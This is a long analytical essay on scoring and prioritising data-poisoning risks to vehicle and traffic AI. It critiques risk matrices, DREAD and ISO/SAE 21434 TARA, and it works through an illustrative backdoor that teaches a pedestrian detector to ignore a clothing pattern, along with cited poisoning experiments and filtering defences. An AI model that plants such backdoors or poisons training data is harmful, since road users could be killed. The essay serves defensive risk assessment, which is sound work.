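Nobody can multiply "high" by "low" without first choosing numbers for them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that ordinal ratings give only an order, so the numbers are labels and their product has no defined meaning. The practical result is that two analysts can agree on every rating and still rank the attacks differently:

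| Scores for low, medium, high | High impact, low likelihood | Medium impact, medium likelihood | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Medium, medium |
| 1, 3, 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | High, low |
| 1, 10, 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Tie |

When impact and likelihood use the same scores for low, medium and high, an attack rated medium on both ranks above one rated high on one scale and low on the other if the square of the medium score is greater than the high score times the low score.

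In the last row, each level stands for ten times as much as the one below. An analyst could get the same order by numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 and adding them, since 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 also tie. The car industry rates ordinary safety hazards this way. According to Krisper, engineers add their ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales. Krisper objects to adding ordinal ranks as much as to multiplying them. That seems too strict, because addition is sound if each step represents the same ratio on every scale, though it is hard to know whether it does.

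Wang, Wang and Ban rate 22 attacks, which form 231 pairs. The choice of scores affects the order within only ten of these pairs. In 174 pairs, one attack has a higher rating on at least one scale and a lower rating on neither, so it ranks first under any sensible scores. In another 47, the two attacks have identical ratings and tie whatever the scores. The remaining ten pairs each contain one of the two attacks with high impact and low likelihood (on localisation that combines several sensors, and on electronic message signs) and one of the five attacks rated medium for both.

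### The weights in the 2002 guide

NIST's 2002 guide suggests a set of weights for its three levels. Likelihood is worth 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1, and impact is worth 100, 50 or 10. A product above 50 is a high risk, a product above 10 and up to 50 is medium, and anything lower is low. Wang, Wang and Ban do not use the weights, but it is simple to apply them to their ratings:

| Impact, likelihood | Attacks | Product | Risk level |
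|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 6 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 | High |
| High, medium | 7 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | Medium |
| Medium, medium | 5 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | Medium |
| High, low | 2 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | Low |
| Medium, low | 1 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | Low |
| Low, low | 1 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | Low |

That makes 6 high risks, 12 medium and 4 low. NIST tells organisations to put a plan in place as soon as possible for a high risk and within a reasonable period for a medium risk, but lets them accept a low one. A carmaker that followed this advice could decide to do nothing about attacks on combined localisation, even though their impact rating means they may kill someone.

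The totals could easily change because nine of the 22 attacks score exactly at a cut-off, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of a poisoning attack to within a hundredth. If medium likelihood were worth 0.51 instead of 0.5, seven attacks would move from medium to high, making 13 high risks. If low likelihood were worth 0.11 instead of 0.1, the attacks on message signs and combined localisation would move from low to medium.

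Under these weights, a death or serious injury also counts only twice as much as a lesser injury. If high impact were worth more than 250 and nothing else changed, the high-low attacks would rank above the medium-medium ones. NIST offers the weights only as an example and admits that the resulting levels "may be subjective", so an analyst who copied them without asking whether they suit traffic would be at fault.

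Instead of calculating a score, an organisation can fill in a lookup table that assigns a level to each pair of ratings. A city that refuses to accept any potentially fatal risk without a plan could mark the cell for high impact and low likelihood as medium. The list would then have 6 high risks, 14 medium and 2 low, and the reason would be clear from the table. NIST's 2012 guide says that tables, and notes giving the reason for each rating, make word-based ratings easier for others to repeat. Repeatable results can still be wrong, though. Even if the level must never fall as impact or likelihood rises, an organisation can fill a three-by-three grid with three levels in 175 ways.

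### The case against risk matrices

The strongest criticism of risk matrices applies even when the analyst chooses sensible weights and gets every rating right. It comes mainly from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, and Krisper builds on his 2008 paper. The criticism starts with the fact that each level covers a range of values, so two attacks in the same cell can differ enormously in risk. A high impact rating, for example, might mean one serious injury or a hundred deaths.

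Cox concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, a figure quoted in the Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). One attack is certain to have a higher expected loss than another only if it is in a higher level on both scales, because two attacks in the same level can still differ. Among the 22 attacks, this holds for 61 of the 231 pairs (26%), which is somewhat better than Cox's figure. In the other pairs, the ratings either tie or could put the two attacks in the wrong order.

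Overlap between cells makes a reversed order possible. Suppose impact and likelihood each run from 0 to 1, and the levels divide each scale into equal thirds. An attack with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 0.33 has an expected loss of 0.33 but gets a low rating in the 2002 table. An attack that scores 0.34 on both has an expected loss of only 0.12 but gets a medium rating.

Krisper gives two examples in which a risk ranking places a fuel leak above another that loses more fuel overall. In the first, taken from Cox, a small leak of one ounce happens five times an hour and a large leak of ten pounds happens once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the large leak gets the higher risk level because each spill is larger. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. In the second example, a car loses half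 a litre a week and a plane loses 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the plane leaks nearly eight times as much as the car despite its lower score.

The military example applies to traffic data because an attacker can automate false reports. A scale that stops at "high" gives the same rating to an attack that succeeds once a month and one that succeeds a thousand times a day.

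Some tables are safer than others. Cox set three conditions for a consistent table:

- Every risk in the lowest level must be smaller than every risk in the highest.
- A small change in a rating must not move a risk straight from the lowest level to the highest.
- Risks in the same level must be roughly equal.

According to Krisper, only one way of filling a three-by-three grid meets these conditions when each scale is divided into equal thirds. It is the pattern in the 2002 guide, with high in the top cell only, low wherever either rating is low, and medium everywhere else. Every attack in the top cell has an expected loss of at least 0.44 and no attack in a low cell exceeds 0.33, so attacks rated high always have a larger expected loss than attacks rated low. The medium cells, however, run from 0.11 to 0.67 and overlap with both. Even the best possible table therefore separates only high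 from low reliably, and 12 of the 22 attacks are rated medium.

Matrices do worst when severe events are the rare ones. Take three attacks with invented values on the same scales from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two grid that divides each scale at 0.5:

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Expected loss | Level in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common nuisance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | Medium |
| Moderate on both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Low |
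| Rare disaster | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | Medium |

The grid ranks the attack with the largest expected loss lowest. More generally, among attacks whose likelihood and impact add up to 0.8, every attack in the low cell has a higher expected loss than every attack in a medium cell. The grid therefore gets all of those comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Another post on Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's argument in similar terms and adds that risks of this kind are quite common.

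The argument may not apply to poisoning. In the list by Wang, Wang and Ban, attacks with higher impact also tend to be more likely, though that may only reflect what researchers publish. If real attacks turn out to be mostly pranks, with an occasional disaster, a matrix would rank them poorly.

### The defence of matrices

Defenders usually reply that a matrix is for sorting risks roughly and getting people to discuss them, not for measurement. Julian Talbot, who writes on risk management, agrees with Cox that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements in them. But he objects that Cox tested a poor example, with a weak table of consequences and no proper descriptions of the likelihood levels. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between analysts, but they would not remove the overlap between cells.

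The reply also describes only part of how people use matrices. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists ranking risks and justifying proposals among their common uses, and both depend on the matrix putting risks in the right order. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* describes a review that found 30 distinct papers, published from 2000 onwards, that recommend matrices as best practice and show one in use, so the petroleum industry, at least, treats them as more than aids to conversation.

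Krisper would replace matrices with ranges and probability distributions. The analyst estimates a plausible range for each quantity, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. This keeps the uncertainty visible. Suppose an attack on traffic forecasts has a 1% to 20% chance of succeeding this year and would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The expected loss is then between $1,000 and $200,000, a 200-fold difference that a rating of "medium, medium" would hide.

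But the figures would still come from the same experts, who have almost no record of past attacks to learn from. NIST's 2012 guide warns that numerical methods lose much of their rigour when subjective judgements are buried in them, and that their benefits may not justify the time experts spend on them. Little direct evidence shows which method leads to better decisions. Krisper finds little or no evidence that matrices work, and concedes that with numerical methods, too, years can pass before an event shows whether an estimate was any good. The mathematical objections to matrices hold without such evidence. They show that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when every rating is right, but not that experts' guesses at probabilities would rank poisoning attacks any better.

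For a list like this one, a reasonable compromise is to trust the matrix to rank attacks at its opposite extremes, and to estimate ranges for the attacks in between. If those ranges overlap heavily, the order of the attacks is unknown.

### Averages and the DREAD score

DREAD, a scoring method associated with Microsoft, averages an analyst's five ratings of a threat: damage, reproducibility (how reliably an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how little effort the attack takes), affected users, and discoverability (how easily an attacker could find the weakness). Damage and affected users concern impact, and the other three concern likelihood, so likelihood gets three-fifths of the weight.

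Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, give DREAD scores to 42 threats to automated vehicles. Two of them sound like training-data poisoning:

| Rating | "Decision AI Model Poisoning" | "Machine learning tampering" |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 4 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | 4 | 2 |
| Exploitability | 3 | 3 |
| Affected users | 4 | 2 |
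| Discoverability | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |
| Average | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The first threat ties with five others for the highest of the 42 scores in the paper, and the second has the lowest. The two threats appear similar, yet the gap between their scores spans the whole ranking.

The definitions explain some of the difference. Wong Paz and colleagues describe the first threat as compromised training data that alter the vehicle's decision-making, and the second as an attack "using machine learning" that could alter data, which might mean that the attacker uses machine learning as a tool. The paper gives no reasons for individual ratings. A poisoned decision model would arguably affect a whole fleet and altered data only a few cars, but it is hard to see why one weakness should be so much easier to find than the other.

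Inconsistent scoring is a more likely explanation. The first 18 threats in the list all score 3 or lower for affected users, and the remaining 24 all score 3 or higher. "Machine learning tampering" is number 11 and "Decision AI Model Poisoning" is number 28. Two lidar threats are split the same way. Overloading the sensor, number 9, has the same five ratings as machine learning tampering, while blinding the sensor, number 20, averages 3.4. Perhaps different people scored the two parts of the list, or the same people changed their standards along the way.

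Three of the printed averages are also wrong. The largest error is for an attack that takes over a car's modem. The attack's ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 average 3.2, not 2.6, and correcting the error moves the attack past 11 other threats.

Very different threats can have the same average score. In the same list, physically destroying a car's sensors is rated 2, 4, 3, 1 and 4, and using a smartphone to make the car see false objects is rated 4, 2, 3, 3 and 2. Both average 2.8, but the first attack is easy and does limited damage to one car, while the second is harder and more harmful. Wong Paz and colleagues do not expect people to destroy sensors often, even though it is easy. DREAD does not rate whether anyone would want to carry out an attack, so this expectation cannot affect the score.

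A very low rating also has little effect on an average. An attack with no chance of success has an expected loss of zero, however much damage it would do, but in DREAD, top marks for damage and affected users would still lift it to a middling score. Averaging can also rank a severe threat too low. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which also uses DREAD, gives a threat to a car's electronic brake controller 5 for damage but only 1 for both reproducibility and exploitability. Its average is 3.0, below the 3.2 for imitating a wireless protocol, which gets only 3 for damage. That order may be right, but the averages alone don't show that the lower score belongs to a threat to the brakes.

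Averages also bunch together. Eight to Late cites an analysis in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. In the list by Wong Paz and colleagues, 79% of the ratings are 3 or 4, and 34 of the 42 threats have the same damage rating, 4. The damage rating therefore barely separates the threats, and their order depends mostly on ease of attack and number of users. Once the errors are corrected, the 42 threats share only eight scores. Changing one rating by one point moves a threat to the next score.

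The 2024 study *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* also ranks poisoning high. It sorts its risks into three levels and places map-database poisoning only in the highest, "critical". The target is a stored map rather than a model's training data, so the nearest entry in the list by Wang, Wang and Ban is the corruption of traffic data at collection or in storage, which they rate high for both impact and likelihood. Both assessments treat the threat as serious, but a defender cannot tell from "critical" alone whether to make the map harder to alter or to limit what a car does when the map is wrong.

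## Scoring poisoned training data with the car industry's standard

Carmakers mostly score threats with ISO/SAE 21434, a vehicle cybersecurity standard published in 2021. Its risk procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5. TARA rates how easy an attack is (its feasibility) instead of how likely it is, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how many people will attempt it. However, an easy attack that nobody wants to carry out can still score highly.

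Vehicle law gives carmakers a strong reason to use such a procedure. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains that, under UN Regulation No. 155, a new type of vehicle cannot get approval unless its maker has a cybersecurity management system and has assessed the risks to the vehicle. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Makers must renew the certificate for their management system every three years.

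In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) interpret the UN rules as requiring TARA itself. The German car industry's association, the VDA, is more cautious. Its *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021) describes the standard as a "reference implementation" that makes certification simpler. A carmaker could presumably use another method if it persuaded the authorities that the method was adequate.

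### From an asset to a risk value

Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce an example from the standard about a car's headlamps:

| Step | What the analyst records | Headlamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something of value, and the property that needs protection | The signal that switches the lamps on and off, which must be correct |
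| Damage scenario | The harm to a road user | The lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree |
| Threat scenario | What could cause the harm | A false signal switches the lamps off |
| Attack path | The attacker's steps | Break into the navigation computer over Bluetooth, then send false signals to the lamp switch |
| Impact rating | Negligible, moderate, major or severe | Severe |
| Feasibility rating | Very low, low, medium or high | Medium |
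| Risk value | 1 to 5 | 4 |

The analyst rates impact in four categories: safety, financial, operational (loss of a vehicle function) and privacy. In the headlamp example, each category has its own risk value, so a safety risk of 4 and an operational risk of 2 are not combined. Benyahya and colleagues describe a single weighted total in which safety and financial harm count ten times as much as the other two. If several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest path.

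The risk value comes from a table. The standard offers this one as an example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This risk matrix has the same faults as any other, but it scores rare disasters more cautiously than the 2002 NIST weights do. An attack with severe impact never gets the lowest risk value, however difficult it is to carry out.

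### How feasibility gets its rating

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The simplest is based only on where the attacker has to be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from nearby, low for one that needs local access and very low for one that needs physical access. The second method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scoring system for software flaws. The third, called attack potential, adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

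| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several such items 9 |

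A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Breier and Hou show how much the methods' ratings can differ for attacks on a car's electronics. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The first two methods rate it very low because the attacker needs physical access. The attack-potential method can give the same attack any of the four ratings. It scores 27 points (very low) for the first person to develop it, but 11 (high) for somebody who copies the published attack and works on their own car. A thief who copies it but has only brief access to the victim's car scores 21 (low). If the impact is major, the risk value for the same chip ranges from 1 to 4.

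### A poisoned pedestrian dataset

Suppose a carmaker trains a pedestrian detector partly on street images from a firm that collects them from many contributors. Before the carmaker obtains the images, an attacker contributes some that teach the detector to ignore anyone wearing a particular pattern. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment.

The asset is the detector, which must work correctly. The damage scenario is that a car hits a pedestrian, and the threat scenario is that poisoned images corrupt the detector. The attack path has four steps: the attacker contributes the images, the carmaker trains the detector on them, the detector passes its tests and goes into cars, and someone wearing the pattern steps into the road.

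| Category | Impact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe | The pedestrian may die |
| Financial | Moderate | The car's owner faces repairs and lost use, much of which insurance may cover |
| Operational | Major | The car loses a function that it needs in order to drive safely |
| Privacy | Negligible | The attacker adds data but does not read any |

The financial rating leaves out the cost of a recall because the standard rates harm to road users. A carmaker may add categories for its own losses, and a recall would probably be rated major or severe there.

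| Factor | Level | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month | 4 | Poisoning methods are public, but the attacker has to adapt one |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | The pattern must work at different distances and in different light |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Anyone can study the dataset and its labelling rules |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | The firm accepts images for months, but not after it releases the dataset |
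| Equipment | Standard | 0 | An ordinary desktop computer is enough |
| **Total** | | **11** | **High feasibility** |

Severe impact and high feasibility give a safety risk of 5, the maximum. The operational risk is 4, the financial risk 3 and the privacy risk 1.

An experiment on street signs supports the equipment rating. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, used a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card to plant a backdoor in a sign classifier. Training the poisoned model took about 17 minutes. That figure is weaker evidence for the time rating, because they controlled the model and did not have to hide the attack. They poisoned half the training data, and accuracy fell from 94% to 6%, which any carmaker would notice. An attacker who must poison a small share of the images, without seeing the carmaker's model, would need more time to experiment.

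Elapsed time is therefore the most debatable factor. If the attack takes six weeks instead of four, the points for elapsed time rise from 4 to 17 and the total from 11 to 24. Feasibility drops from high to low, skipping medium, and the safety risk falls from 5 to 3. If the analyst also decides the attacker needs restricted information about how the carmaker trains its models, the total reaches 27, feasibility becomes very low and the risk falls to 2.

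The scale also varies between sources. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months. With that value, the six-week attack would total 17 points, which is medium feasibility, and the safety risk would be 4.

The shorter time has some precedent. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives high feasibility to an attack step that takes an expert 14 days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited opportunity. Breier and Hou would also rate a hardware attack as carried out by someone copying a known method, since methods spread during the well over a decade that cars stay on the road. The same reasoning seems sound for poisoning, which would favour a safety risk of 5.

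The other factors matter less in this example. Requiring several experts instead of one brings the total to 13, which is still rated high. A moderate window of opportunity brings it to 14, which is rated medium and gives a risk of 4.

The simplest of the three methods would have a different problem, because it gives different risk scores to attacks that would leave the detector equally dangerous. If an attacker uploads images over the internet, the method rates feasibility as high and the safety risk as 5. If an employee of the firm changes the same images on a disk in the office, the attack needs physical access, so the method rates feasibility as very low and the risk as 2.

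Schröder and Breier measured the attacker's effort in seconds, computing resources and steps, and concluded that these could not sensibly be combined into a single value, so they would be wary of any total. The standard avoids the problem of units by giving everything points, but somebody still had to decide that raising the time needed from one month to six adds 13 points, while raising the expertise needed from proficient to expert adds three.

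### Where the standard fits badly

The standard starts from an "item", meaning one or more components that perform a function in the vehicle. A training dataset is never in the vehicle, so an analyst who draws the item's boundary around the car's computers could miss it.

The standard offers a way to handle this, because its definition of an asset includes data and it has a chapter on work shared between companies. VDA's template for such work makes the carmaker responsible for the TARA, while the supplier checks it against a general TARA of its own product. The two companies record their responsibilities in a cybersecurity interface agreement. VDA also includes "backend systems", such as a carmaker's servers, in its goal of building security in from the start. A carmaker could therefore name the dataset as an asset and require its supplier to record who contributed each image and who changed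 it.

That works if there is a supplier to sign the agreement. There may be nobody willing to sign for an open dataset that thousands of strangers have contributed to, and its distributor may not know where every image came from. The carmaker would then have to check the images itself or treat them as untrustworthy.

A second difficulty is that the risk value hardly reflects how many cars run the detector. The highest impact rating is "severe", whether the detector runs in one car or a million. A carmaker could add an impact category for fleet size, but the highest risk value in the example table would still be 5.

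Breier and Hou deal with this problem for hardware by considering separately whether an attack on one unit also compromises others, for example because all the cars share a secret key. If it does, and the impact is major or severe, they require the analyst to rate the attack as if the hardware had no resistance to it until test results show otherwise. They exclude tampering in the supply chain because the attacker's opportunities and the available evidence are different, but the rule would transfer well to datasets. Before a carmaker could lower the feasibility rating on the grounds that it inspects its images, it would have to plant some poisoned ones and show that the inspection found them.

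A third difficulty is timing. The window of opportunity usually describes access to a car or component, whereas a backdoor needs two windows, one to poison the data and another, perhaps years later, to show the trigger. In the example, the attacker had to contribute images before the dataset was released, but anyone can wear the pattern on a street at any time afterwards.

The poisoning may also have happened before the carmaker starts its TARA. The carmaker then needs to estimate the chance that the images are already corrupt, not how easily somebody could corrupt them later. Closing the dataset to new contributors would make the window of opportunity "difficult", which adds nine points and brings the example's total to 20. The safety risk would fall from 5 to 3 even though every poisoned image would still be in the dataset.

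Finally, none of the five factors directly measures how well an attack stays hidden. The analyst can count the effort of hiding it towards time or expertise, as the example does, but the score still leaves out the effect of going unnoticed. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor. The standard requires continued monitoring after a vehicle goes on sale, which could uncover a strange series of accidents, but by then the detector would already be in the fleet.

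### The specification for AI in vehicles

A newer specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals with training data directly. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in production vehicles, including their interactions with AI outside the vehicle if these can affect the vehicle's safety. Its chapter on data covers the life cycle and safety analysis of a dataset.

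This helps with the problem of the vehicle's boundary, because the carmaker has to examine the data as well as the finished detector. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies the ISO/PAS 8800 guidelines to perception software, from collecting and labelling the images to selecting and maintaining them. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies them to an object detector but does not cover every requirement.

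However, the specification mainly concerns accidents and mistakes. Its scope lists inadequate outputs from the AI, systematic errors and random hardware faults as the causes of danger. Poisoned images could count as a systematic error, and records of where the data came from would help to trace them. But a check for missing or mislabelled pedestrians is designed to catch accidental errors, so an attacker picks images that pass it. Carmakers therefore need both ISO/PAS 8800 to examine the dataset and ISO/SAE 21434 to consider who might want to corrupt it.

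### Attempts to improve the procedure

Benyahya and colleagues designed TARA 2.0 for vehicles that drive themselves within set limits (level 4) or anywhere (level 5). They add the level of automation as a sixth feasibility factor, because a driver or remote operator may be able to step in during an attack. In their trial on the main driving computer of a level 4 vehicle, they rated the feasibility of feeding false position data into the car's internal network as medium. The rating would be high at level 5.

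For the pedestrian dataset, an alert driver might brake in time. This fits better under impact than feasibility, like a platoon's emergency brakes, because it would not make the images harder to poison.

TARA 2.0 also scores each feasibility factor from 0 to 3, so moving a factor by one level changes the total by only one point, and the disagreement over four weeks or six would matter much less. But it weights every step on every factor equally, which is no better justified than the standard's points.

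The most unusual addition in TARA 2.0 is an index of the assessors' objectivity. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps they examined in ordinary TARA depend on expert opinion. In TARA 2.0, the experts rate four things from 0 to 1: their certainty, whether several groups took part, their use of measurements or automated tools, and their impartiality. The index is the average of these ratings. In the trial, the experts gave themselves 1 for involving several groups and 0.5 for impartiality, since some worked for carmakers. With invented scores of 0.9 for certainty and 0.6 for measurements or tools, the index would be (0.9 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

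Readers can at least use the index to see which ratings are mostly guesswork. But the experts assess their own work, so an overconfident team would score better than a modest one. A team also scores better for having several experts, even though the index doesn't measure whether they agreed.

Marques and colleagues try to reduce the reliance on opinion by taking ratings from CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 types of attack. Each entry lists a typical severity, the likelihood of the attack and the skill it requires. Marques and colleagues give low, medium and high the values 1, 3 and 5, then add likelihood and skill to get feasibility. Their method gives the two headlamp attacks risks of 3 and 2, compared with 4 and 2 in the standard's example.

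The match on the second attack is misleading because the skill score is reversed. An attack that requires high skill gets 5 points, which makes it look more feasible than one that requires low skill. The second attack, which overloads a Bluetooth connection, has medium likelihood and requires low skill, so it scores 3 + 1 = 4. If low skill were worth 5, as it should be, the total would be 8, the feasibility would move up a level and the risk would be 3. The first attack requires medium skill, so its score would not change, and neither result would match the standard's.

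Catalogues do not remove disagreement either. Simon, Hammi and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* that different authorities may give the same software flaw different severity scores, and that people commonly report the highest. They also cite research in which severity scores poorly predicted which flaws attackers exploit. A catalogue entry for a poisoned dataset could at best describe the attack in general, so the analyst would still have to judge how the particular carmaker checks its images and what the detector does in traffic.

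### How far assessors agree

People who use the standard report that assessors often disagree. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, who work for a large parts supplier, list the difficulty of rating feasibility consistently among the standard's problems in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022). Breier and Hou, summarising their findings, report that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways. Benyahya and colleagues cite a workshop on accidental vehicle hazards in which the experts' experience and cultural biases influenced the ratings. These are good reasons to expect assessors to disagree about a poisoned dataset, but they do not show how much.

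*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system for payments by AI agents, reports more encouraging results from another field. Eight people assessed threats independently after two practice examples. They rated 21 characteristics of each threat, and a formula converted the ratings into a severity level. Pairs of raters arrived at the same level 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 98.0%). Their results matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases.

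That figure does not account for chance agreement. If two raters each put 90% of threats in one level and 10% in another at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The raters also worked from a shared description of each threat. In a TARA, assessors must first identify the assets and attack paths, and an assessor who does not think of the dataset as an asset will not rate it.

A fair test for the car industry would give several teams the same vehicle and list of data suppliers, without mentioning poisoning. It would record how many teams included the dataset, which points they gave each factor, and how far apart their risk values were. The points would be the most useful result, because two teams could both reach a risk value of 3 while disagreeing about how the attack works.

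## From risk scores to defence priorities

Wang, Wang and Ban write that attacks with high impact and high likelihood should get high priority for defence. This sounds obvious, but a score describes only the attack, and a defender also has to choose among defences. Going straight from "this attack scores highest" to "defend against it first" requires four assumptions:

- The scores put the attacks in order of expected loss.
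- Defences cost about the same and work about equally well.
- Attackers do not switch to another target when a defence stops them.
- Each defence works against only one attack.

### When the highest score should come first

Risk ratings only partly meet the first condition, because a risk matrix can rank attacks in the wrong order. But even exact figures for expected loss would not be enough to decide which attacks to defend against first.

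Suppose a city expects to lose 100 this year from false traffic reports and 40 from false messages to its signals, and can afford one defence. The best filter for traffic reports would cut the first loss by 10%, saving 10. A plausibility check on signal messages would cut the second by 80%, saving 32. The city should protect the signals first, even though false traffic reports have a risk score two and a half times as high.

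Price matters as well. If the filter cost a quarter as much as the check, it would save 10 for a sum that buys only 8 of savings from the check. It would then be better value, provided the city had a good use for the money left over. The quantity to compare is therefore

value of a defence = expected loss × share of the loss prevented ÷ cost

A risk score estimates the loss from an attack, but not how much of that loss a defence would prevent or what the defence would cost. Starting with the highest score still works when losses vary much more than the effectiveness and cost of defences. If two attacks have losses of 100 and 40 and their defences cost the same, the larger loss should come first as long as its defence is at least 40% as effective as the other. With losses of 1,000 and 10, the threshold falls to 1%. Starting with the highest score is also quick, easy to explain to a city council,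 and possible without data on defences, which are scarce. An analyst who estimates effectiveness adds another guess to the two already in the score. A sensible compromise is to use the scores to decide which attacks to seek defences against first, then choose which defences to buy by comparing the loss each would prevent with its cost.

The third assumption fails if attackers adapt. Suppose an attacker can cause a loss of 100 with false traffic reports or 90 with false signal messages, finds both equally easy, and chooses the more harmful. Blocking only the false reports reduces the loss by just 10, because the attacker switches to signal messages. Blocking only the false signal messages doesn't reduce it at all. Blocking both prevents the full loss of 100, so once the reports are blocked, adding the signal defence prevents a loss of 90. How often attackers switch depends on their motive.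 Someone who wants to cause a traffic jam can do so in several ways, but a driver who wants a green light gains nothing by attacking charging stations.

The fourth assumption ignores defences that work against several attacks. A defence that cut three separate losses of 40 by 30% each would save 36, more than either option in the city's first choice. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea. A traffic planner receives reports of traffic volumes, some of them false, and has a list of possible attacks with an estimate of how each would distort the reports. The planner works out the best routes for drivers under each attack and groups the attacks that call for similar routes, because these do not need separate defences. The planner then sends a limited supply of sensors, such as drones with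 little flight time, to the roads where readings would best distinguish the groups.

Yu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a model of Anaheim, California, with 914 stretches of road. They developed it partly because planning for the worst possible attack often makes defenders too cautious. But the method assumes that the planner has listed the real attack, and a new kind of attack might not be on the list.

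### Defences for training data

Defences differ in which data they protect, so an analyst has to match them to the attack and not just to its score.

| Defence | Data protected | Attacks it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on where data came from | Training; also live messages | Swapped files, unknown contributors, forged messages | False data from a legitimate source |
| Filtering | Training | Flipped labels, altered features, backdoors | Poison that resembles clean data |
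| Robust training | Training | A small share of poisoned examples | Subtle poison; sometimes lower accuracy |
| Anomaly detection | Training or live | Implausible readings or movements | Plausible false data |
| Comparison with trusted roadside data | Mainly live | False GPS signals, false queue data, abnormal driving | Roads without sensors; corrupted roadside data |

Checking the origin of data defends against attacks in which somebody replaces or forges it. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million public images, by buying expired web domains that the collection pointed to. Comparing each image with a digital fingerprint of the original would expose such a swap, but it would not expose images that a contributor had poisoned before supplying them.

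The same idea can protect live data. Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, address attacks on the video that a remote operator uses to drive a car. Encrypting all the video could slow it down, so they embed a small encrypted code in each frame, with details such as the frame's number, time and location. A false frame would lack a valid code. They ran the system on a real drive but did not report a detection rate.

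Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the usual approach as looking for anomalies, often in the patterns that a neural network extracts from each example. The approach works badly if poisoned examples look normal. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most training-stage defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label poisoning and stealthy backdoors. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had altered features and correct labels.

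Han and colleagues' filter, SAGE, starts from a small set of examples that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. A neural network trained on separate pictures measures how similar each remaining example is to the verified ones, and the filter removes those that most resemble the known poison. One test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 500 poisoned examples among 50,000. It included three attacks without triggers, each meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. Against these, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned examples in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

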